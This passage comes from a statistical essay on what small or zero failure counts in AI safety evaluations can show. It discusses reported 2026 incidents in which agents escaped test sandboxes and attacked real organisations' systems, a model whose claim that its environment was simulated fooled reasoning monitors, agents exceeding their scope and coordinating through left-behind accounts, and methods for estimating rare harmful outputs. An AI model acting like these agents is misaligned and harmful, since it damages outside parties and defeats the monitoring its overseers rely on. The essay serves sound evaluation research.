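All of these limits depend on the transport assumption introduced earlier, that success rates in deployment, after any sequence of events, are no higher than those measured from prepared states. They also depend on the agent being unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

Prepared states can differ from the states an agent reaches by itself. An agent that has reached the third milestone by itself may have notes, passwords or knowledge of failed approaches that testers didn't include in the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate the success rate on the whole task.

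Agents also succeed in ways that testers didn't intend. In one of Anthropic's pwn challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was supposed to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret text. After many failed attempts, it searched the computer's files and found the text. An upper bound on its chance of exploiting the flaw would not have been an upper bound on its chance of obtaining the text.

Better tools have an especially large effect on tasks with several steps. If a new tool doubles the success rate at each of the four milestones from 8.8% to 17.6%, passing all four in a row becomes 16 times as likely. The limit for an agent that restarts after every failure then falls from 169 attempts to 13. The browser harness far more than doubled o3-mini's success rate on the DNA order.

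Human help can have a similar effect. Suppose a person completes the first milestone for the agent, and each later failure sends the agent back only to the second. The ten failed test runs at the first milestone are then irrelevant. The other thirty allow a common success rate of up to 11.6%, so the same counting argument supports only 8 attempts.

More attempts raise the risk even if nothing else changes. With restarts and a success rate of 8.8%, ten times as many attempts raise the bound on the risk from 1% to about 10%. If the agent also learns from its failures, its success rate rises, and a bound calculated from the original rate no longer holds.

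A zero may also not hold for the next model. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 hacking challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25. The suite included network attacks, but these totals don't show whether either model solved one. To allow for later models improving, Google sets alert thresholds well below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. That assumption depends on how quickly abilities grow, which a count of zero doesn't measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro has already reached the alert threshold for helping people with cyberattacks.

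### Reporting a zero result

An accurate report of a zero names the unit, gives the number of attempts and states the assumption behind each bound. For milestone tests, it also has to state how many attempts the claim covers and how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. "Claude 3.7 Sonnet cannot attack computer networks" would go far beyond Anthropic's evidence. A better summary would be:

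Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four expert-built network challenges (two easy, two medium) in 30 attempts at each. It had a command line, Python, a code editor and standard security-testing tools. If attempts are independent, the average success rate per attempt on these four challenges is at most 2.5% (one-sided 95% upper bound). If the four are a random sample of similar challenges, the chance of solving a new one within 30 attempts is at most 52.7%. The challenges were not drawn at random, so the second bound is only a rough guide. Neither bound covers hard challenges, which Anthropic did not run, or other tools, human help or later models. In a separate test with a specialised attack harness, the model extracted all the target data from two of three simulated networks, with five attempts at each.

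## The 2026 cyber-evaluation incidents and what small samples would have shown

Testers usually intend hacking challenges to affect only simulated machines. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. In such a search, a failure is any action against a real system outside the exercise, whether or not the agent solves the challenge.

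Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic groups these into three incidents, one for each victim organisation it identified.

| Model | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data |
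| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered one company's infrastructure |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so a count based on their complaints would have been zero.

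### Six runs in 141,006

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501, or about 0.004%. If every run independently had that chance of failure, most samples of ordinary size would contain no failures.

| Runs in the sample | Chance of seeing no case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 65.3% |
| 70,400 | 5.0% |

A team would need about 70,400 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 1,000 runs, it would see none about 96% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound would be correct, but it is 70 times the observed rate. The observed rate is also uncertain because it rests on six cases, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about one in 51,000 to one in 11,000.

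### Where the six runs came from

These calculations treat the 141,006 runs as interchangeable, but they were not. All three incidents arose in environments that one outside partner, the security company Irregular, had built for Anthropic. If the other runs had no chance of failure, the pooled rate is the failure rate in the affected group multiplied by that group's share of all runs. The rate in a small group can therefore be far higher than the pooled rate. The table shows how much higher for several possible group sizes.

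| Runs in the affected group | Failure rate in that group | Runs of that kind needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 (all) | 0.004% | 70,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 4,992 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 498 |
| 100 | 6% | 49 |

The last three group sizes are hypothetical, but the same six failures appear in every row. Adding thousands of runs from harmless environments would lower the pooled rate without making any agent safer. A later section describes separate release conditions for each group of tasks, which prevent this.

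The six runs are also not independent, because four of them form a cluster from the same evaluation. In that evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. In all four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead.

One rough correction is to count incidents instead of runs, which gives a rate of one per 47,002 runs. At that rate, a sample of 70,400 runs would contain no incidents 22% of the time instead of 5%, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 140,800 runs, almost as many as Anthropic reviewed. Even this correction may be too small, because a single misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access made all three incidents possible. If they count as one event, the data are hardly enough to estimate a rate.

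### A fourth incident and a larger denominator

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times before looking for other ways to finish. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one from this incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for an independent review by METR.

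The total is now seven runs, but dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong because the seventh run was not among the 141,006. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, which makes the agents look about 2,900 times safer than the July figure did, although the agents had not changed. The larger pool includes training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subordinate agents, most of which gave an agent no comparable opportunity to attack anyone.

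A search can also overlook failures in the transcripts it does cover. In the September search, an automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but the upper bound on the search's miss rate is 52.7% even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents. They probably weren't a random sample, because people tend to design a search with the known cases in mind.

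Anthropic also tested monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. If a search detects only a share s of failures, a search of n runs that finds none gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(s·n) instead of 3/n. Detecting only half the failures doubles the bound.

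In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that combined signs of a simulation with signs of a real network and could not be solved within the permitted scope. With no failures in zero runs of that situation, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate there was 100%, however many other tests the model had passed.

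Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one failure would be 96% with two runs at the 80% rate, or with nine runs at the 30% rate. By contrast, 1,000 runs at the pooled rate would show no failures 96% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the new test's advantage, because Anthropic designed it after learning what had gone wrong, and the company is cautious about applying the simulated rates to real systems. But it suggests that the missing scenario was a bigger problem than the number of runs.

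Small samples can also be falsely reassuring. In July, Anthropic noted that only its most recent model had stopped after recognising that its target was real, and took this as one reason for cautious optimism. The incident record contained only one run of that model. When Anthropic later restarted the run from intermediate points, the model continued its attack in most of the restarts.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The incidents are statistically dependent because they involved the same partner, but the open connection only gave the models an opportunity, and they responded to it differently. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but in September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness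 in the models.

### Ten of AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate in far fewer runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

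AISI's ten cases in 122 runs give a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. That rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's pooled rate. At 8.2%, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Part of the gap comes from the definition of failure, since AISI included unsuccessful attempts and Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real system. AISI also examined a single evaluation with the internet open throughout, while Anthropic pooled a large collection of different evaluations.

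The pooled 8.2% describes none of the seven models well. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining nine affected runs must therefore be Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
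| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Upper bound 6.6% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The limits for the five other models are one-sided, and the rest are Wilson intervals. The 6.6% bound is on the average rate across that group's 44 runs, not on each model's rate. AISI's summary doesn't break down the 44 runs by model, but at least one model must have had eight runs or fewer. After eight clean runs, the upper bound is 31.2%. An agent as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would have a 15% chance of completing eight runs without one. The five models clearly did better than Mythos 5 as a group, but these runs don't show that each of them is safer.

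GPT-5.6 Sol had a single affected run, which a small sample could easily have missed. If its true failure rate is one in 35, another 35 runs would show no failures 36% of the time.

All these limits assume that runs are independent, but AISI found direct evidence that some were not. One agent left public messages explaining to other agents on the same challenge how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The interval of 11.4% to 35.2% for Mythos 5 is therefore probably too narrow.

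The runs also differed in their instructions. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, but agents also broke them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could and could not use the internet. If a future test with corrected prompts produced no failures in 122 runs, the upper bound for agents with correct prompts would be 2.4%, but the result would not be evidence about agents whose instructions contain a similar mistake.

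### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI then used the July incident to design a test that could not reach real systems. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), it examined whether OpenAI's newest model would attempt a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). AISI started agents partway through a task, with a summary of what had supposedly happened so far, to avoid repeating hours of earlier work. Long-running agents routinely replace their history with such summaries when it becomes too long to process.

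Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were off again, and AISI expects they would have blocked much of this behaviour.

The article reports percentages but not the number of runs, which is needed to calculate confidence intervals. The rounded percentages still rule out some sample sizes. The smallest sample that fits 29.2% is 24 runs with 7 attacks, and the smallest that fits 6.3% is 16 runs with 1 attack. If both models had the same number of runs, and that number was below 200, it must have been 48, 96, 144 or 192. The next table shows what three possible sample sizes would imply. These are examples, not AISI's actual counts.

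| Runs (Astra / Sol) | Interval for Astra | Interval for Sol | Interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 / 16 | 14.9% to 49.2% | 1.1% to 28.3% | −3.4 to 43.6 |
| 48 / 48 | 18.2% to 43.2% | 2.1% to 16.8% | 7.7 to 37.5 |
| 192 / 192 | 23.2% to 36.0% | 3.6% to 10.6% | 15.5 to 30.2 |

The last column combines the two models' Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are p₁ and p₂, with intervals from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the lower end for the difference is

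(p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²),

and the upper end is

(p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The observed difference is 22.9 points in every row. With 48 or more independent runs each, Astra's rate would be clearly higher than Sol's. With 24 and 16 runs, the interval would include zero. If runs that start from the same summary form clusters, the intervals should be wider than these.

The meaning of GPT-5.5's zero depends on the sample size in the same way. With 48 runs, its upper bound would be 6.1%, and the data would not clearly distinguish it from Sol. If two equally risky models had three attacks between them in 48 runs each, all three would come from the same model 24% of the time. With 192 runs, the bound would be 1.5%, and the 12-to-0 split would be very hard to attribute to luck.

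### The same models in other tests

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the result was 0.0% for Astra and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, which ranks the two models in the opposite order from AISI's simulation. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat, by AISI's definition, in 12.6% of runs in AISI's ordinary hacking tests.

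| Test | Event counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the assigned scope | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| AISI's simulated internet | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI's hacking tests | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to solve the task | 12.6% | – |
| AISI's July runs | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% | – |

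These tests count different events, so the percentages don't contradict one another. But someone would choose Astra as the safer model after seeing only the first row, and Sol after seeing only the second. More runs of OpenAI's test would not resolve this disagreement, because the zero applies only under that test's conditions.

A developer can also train away a failure in one scenario without removing it from others, so it matters whether a model's training included anything similar to the test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain how the scope test relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. The company also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

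Small details of a test can change the result a great deal. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. In AISI's simulation, Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems. Astra also often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. The failure rate might have been different if a person had answered "no". A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its simulated results.

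Some reports of zero failures don't include enough information to calculate any bound on the failure rate. In August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, and to calculate a bound, readers would also need to know how many of those runs gave the agent internet access.

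## Estimating harmful outputs too rare to count directly

A language model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth. Safety benchmarks usually send each request to a model only one to three times, which is too few to catch most such lapses. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) instead collected up to 100 replies to each prompt.

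The study covers four models and 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five prompts for each of 18 categories of risk, such as fraud or weapons. Each model replied to every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, for a total of 9,000 replies per model. Another language model judged whether each reply was a failure. The next table shows why three replies per prompt miss so many failures.

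| Failure rate on one prompt | Chance of no failure in 3 replies | Chance of no failure in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% |

As expected from the table, every model had a smaller share of failure-free prompts after 100 replies than after three. By contrast, Broadwater found that estimates of the average failure rate over all prompts settle after about 20 to 50 replies. In a preliminary test of Google's Gemma 3N E4B, this average was already above zero with one reply per prompt. The failure rate in that test was 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

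Another version of the paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), concludes that testing with few replies per prompt substantially underestimates the risk. Such testing does undercount the prompts that ever fail, but it doesn't bias the average failure rate. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 5% chance of failing on its first reply, so an average based on one reply per prompt is noisier but not systematically too low.

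The number of replies also can't fully explain the study's main contrast. With three replies per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 on a scale that gives a reply 1 if it is safe, 0.5 if it lacks a clear refusal and 0 if it is harmful or incoherent. Its 9,000 replies to the same prompts at the same temperature imply a score of 0.876 on that scale. The gap is about six standard errors, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring.

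### From a failure rate to a number of incidents

To forecast incidents after release, Broadwater multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. The table gives the results per 100,000 queries for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under three definitions of failure.

| Replies that count as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
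| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or incoherent | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma looks 2.5 to 11 times as risky as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the definition. Gemma failed to refuse clearly in 14% of its replies, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote incoherent text in 6% of its replies. The judge was instructed to fail any reply that didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if the content was safe, so some of Gemma's 19,504 incidents would harm nobody.

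These figures are less precise than they look because they come from only 90 prompts. If a model's replies to the same prompt are mostly alike, the standard error of Gemma's 19.5% is about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval would then be roughly 11,000 to 28,000 incidents per 100,000 similar queries.

The choice of prompts matters even more. Benchmark writers design these prompts to provoke failures, and ordinary users mostly ask for other things. If one real query in 1,000 resembled the benchmark and the rest never caused a failure, Gemma's expected count would drop from 19,504 to about 20. Broadwater limits the estimates to the conditions tested and adds that the formula assumes independent replies. The expected number is the same without independence, but dependence changes when incidents occur, so a service might have none for weeks and then thousands in a day.

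Counting works well for failure rates of a few percent. But by the rule of three, showing that the rate on a single prompt is below one in a million would take about 3 million failure-free replies. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such low rates from far fewer samples.

### Importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first tested how many harmful replies repeated sampling would reveal. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

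Some of this increase may come from errors by the judge, which is another language model. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 10,000 safe ones. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and when the failure rate is very low, even a few mistakes can distort the estimate.

To need fewer samples, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model and then correct for the change. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and one direction in these activations is associated with refusing. Partly removing it makes harmful replies more common, a technique known as activation steering. The researchers collect k replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure rate as

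(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes exactly this reply, and q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the unsafe version. The ratio p/q is the reply's weight, so a harmful reply that is 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

Suppose the original model replies harmfully once in 10,000 times. A direct test with 500 replies would find no failure 95% of the time. If the unsafe version replies harmfully 20% of the time, 500 of its replies will include about 100 harmful ones. With a weight of 1/2,000 each, the estimate is

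(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001,

which is the correct rate. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need 1.25 million replies to match that.

The example is unrealistically favourable because every harmful reply has the same weight. In real tests the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues limit this variation by steering only the first part of a reply or by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched counts from 10,000 direct replies. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts. All of these tests used single replies from small models.

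The result depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. Suppose half of the original model's failures in the example were of a second kind, which the unsafe version writes only once in 100,000 replies. A test of 500 replies would miss this kind 99.5% of the time and give an estimate of about half the true rate, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable. In the remaining tests, a single such reply would have a weight of 5 and push the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. These rare overestimates keep the long-run average correct.

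Mixing the original model into the unsafe version ensures that the unsafe version can write any reply the original can. This guarantee is weak in practice, because with an even mix, a 20-token reply may still be a million times less likely from the unsafe version than from the original.

No one has confirmed the method's accuracy at the lowest rates either. The comparison with direct counts left out every request that had no harmful replies in 10,000. For one request, the researchers estimate that Phi-4 would reply harmfully five times in a trillion, a rate too low to verify by counting. Their estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is zero. The method gives an estimate of zero when the unsafe version's sample contains no harmful replies. The rule of three can't turn that zero into an upper bound for the original model, because harmful replies missing from the sample might have very large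 weights.

An accurate estimate for one request may not hold when another user words the request differently. Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies sampled for each wording, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst rewordings.

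*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a related method that samples the model's internal activations instead of steering its replies.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Since prompts differ so much, a developer also needs to know how bad the worst one will be among the many that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller set. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour and convert it into a score,

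ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to higher scores.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test of 1,000 have failure rates of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single riskiest prompt has a rate of 10⁻⁴. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reduces −log₁₀ p from 6 to 4, or by one third, and the forecast applies the same reduction to each further tenfold increase in prompts.

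| Number of prompts | Failure rate of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Small changes in the test data have a large effect on the forecast. If the riskiest test prompt had a failure rate of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

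In their main experiment, the researchers tested whether two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training) would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

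The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The forecasts were more reliable with larger test sets, and 86% were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000.

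A smaller experiment counted actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, and the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

All of these forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers may learn which wordings work and concentrate on them, or find a type of prompt that the test set doesn't contain. A line fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts can't account for either. The trend may also stop being straight further out. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasts from 1,000 prompts to a billion remain untested. The method also gives no interval around its forecasts.

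Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance-sampling estimates, without fitting a line. They took the share of test prompts whose failure rate exceeds some threshold and used the earlier formula for repeated uses to calculate the chance that at least one of many new prompts exceeds it. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted this risk for the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, which probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups and made the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

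### Guaranteed lower bounds

Importance sampling and extrapolation both give estimates that can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower limit on the failure rate for a given prompt, and the true rate is certain to be at least that high.

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a choice of the next token. The model computes a probability for each choice, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. The researchers' program explores paths that are fairly likely and whose activations resemble those of known harmful replies. It can stop following a path once the text is harmful, because every continuation counts as harmful too. The program then adds up the probabilities of the harmful paths it has found to get a lower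 bound on the failure rate. If it finds three, with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the failure rate is at least 3.5 in a million. If the activations are a poor guide, the program finds fewer harmful paths and the bound is lower, but it is still correct.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 0.4, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was 1.34 in a million. Direct sampling with the same budget produced no harmful replies, and the upper limit of its two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval was 10.0%, the limit that about 35 replies with no harmful ones would give. Based on these two bounds, the probability could be anywhere from about one in 750,000 to one in ten.

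In four such experiments, the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, because they came from ordinary sampling and the new method does not lower them. A lower bound can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe, although Nazeri and colleagues describe their work as a framework for certifying safety. A useful upper bound from the same tree would require finding harmless replies that together make up nearly all of the probability. This is hard even for a very predictable model, because if each token in a reply has a probability of 95%, a reply of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.6%.

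Some of the lower bounds are also too small to matter. The smallest above zero was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, a rate at which no service would ever produce a failure. The guarantee applies to harm as defined by the researchers' rule for recognising it, which in several experiments was a list of keywords. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three software tools, including Scapy, which has many legitimate uses.

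### From single replies to agents

None of these methods has been fully tested on agents that take many steps. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations that multiplies the weights from all the turns, but they haven't tried it. Multiplying the weights could make the estimate much less precise. If variation in the weights made 100 steered replies only as informative as 80 direct ones at each turn, then after 20 independent turns, 500 steered runs would be only as informative as about six direct ones. The formula also needs a simulation of the user or environment, and any errors in that simulation carry over to the estimate.

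Jones and colleagues tested harmful actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, only with multiple-choice questions. Applying their method to real agent runs would take many runs, because the analyst needs a failure probability for every task. With 1,000 tasks and 100 runs per task, that would be 100,000 runs. The tree search of Nazeri and colleagues covers replies of up to 128 tokens, but a single agent step can be longer.

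*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents BOA, a program that extends tree search to agents. BOA tries different continuations of the agent's text, four tokens at a time. When a continuation contains a valid command to a tool, BOA runs it in a test environment and continues from the result. It covers a range of early choices first, then prioritizes branches that look unsafe.

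BOA ignores runs whose probability is too low compared with other text of the same length. Its safety score is

(probability of the safe runs above the limit) / (probability of all runs above the limit).

A score of 1 means that every run with a probability above the limit is safe, but the agent can still be unsafe because many unlikely runs can add up to a large risk. Suppose an agent takes one of a few common, safe paths 90% of the time and deletes a database the other 10%. When it deletes the database, it can word its reasoning in a million different ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. If the limit is one in a million, BOA leaves out all of the unsafe runs and gives the agent a score of 1.

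The researchers tested BOA on four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents. They allowed ten minutes of search per prompt. They report that BOA found unsafe runs that they had missed when testing only the most probable reply or a few random ones. They chose half of the prompts because the four models' results had differed on them in an earlier test, so the findings don't show how common unsafe runs are in ordinary use.

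The scores in the experiments also seem to differ from the definition. Lin and colleagues describe them as the fraction of explored runs that the judge considers safe, without weighting by probability. Because BOA searches for unsafe branches, this fraction could make an agent look more dangerous than it is. A developer can still replay the unsafe runs to look for the cause.

BOA also assumes that the environment always responds to a given command in the same way, but a real website or shared server can respond differently from one run to the next. In AISI's July tests, for example, some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, which a search with fixed responses would not cover.

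## Setting the sample size and failure limit before a radiology agent study

Most agent tests still rely on counting failures, so testers must decide how many runs to make and how many failures to accept. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) fixed most of these decisions before their main runs in October 2026. The team, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested whether automatic checks stop agents from writing false information into patients' records.

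Six agents worked in a simulated radiology department with invented patients. Their three tasks were to record whether a finding had reached the referring doctor, draft notes for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment) and update the status of a follow-up examination. The team wrote 16 scenarios for each task, 48 in all, and made a second version of 43 of them with a misleading statement added, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung in a transfer letter.

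Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 runs:

- ordinary access permissions only
- permissions plus 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited document must exist and concern the right patient
- permissions, rules and a second language model that checked whether the sources supported each entry.

A run counted as a failure if the agent made at least one entry that could immediately affect a patient's care. Three radiologists had set the severity of each scenario's typical error in advance, and a program without a language model did the scoring.

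The scenario was the unit of analysis. With permissions only, 21 scenarios produced no serious error with any of the six agents, and three produced a serious error with all six, so runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. The average failure rate with permissions only was 19.4%, with a margin of nearly 7 percentage points either way. Treating the 546 runs as independent would have given a margin of 3.3 points.

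### The choice of 48 scenarios

The team chose the sample size for precision. In development, the difference between two arrangements on the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the team expected a margin of about 9 points for one agent over all 48 scenarios and about 16 points over the 16 scenarios of one task. The usual formula gives a slightly smaller margin for all 48 scenarios, 2.01 × 0.26/√48 = 0.075, or 7.5 points, so the plan seems cautious. The actual margins for single agents ranged from 3.8 to 9.2 points.

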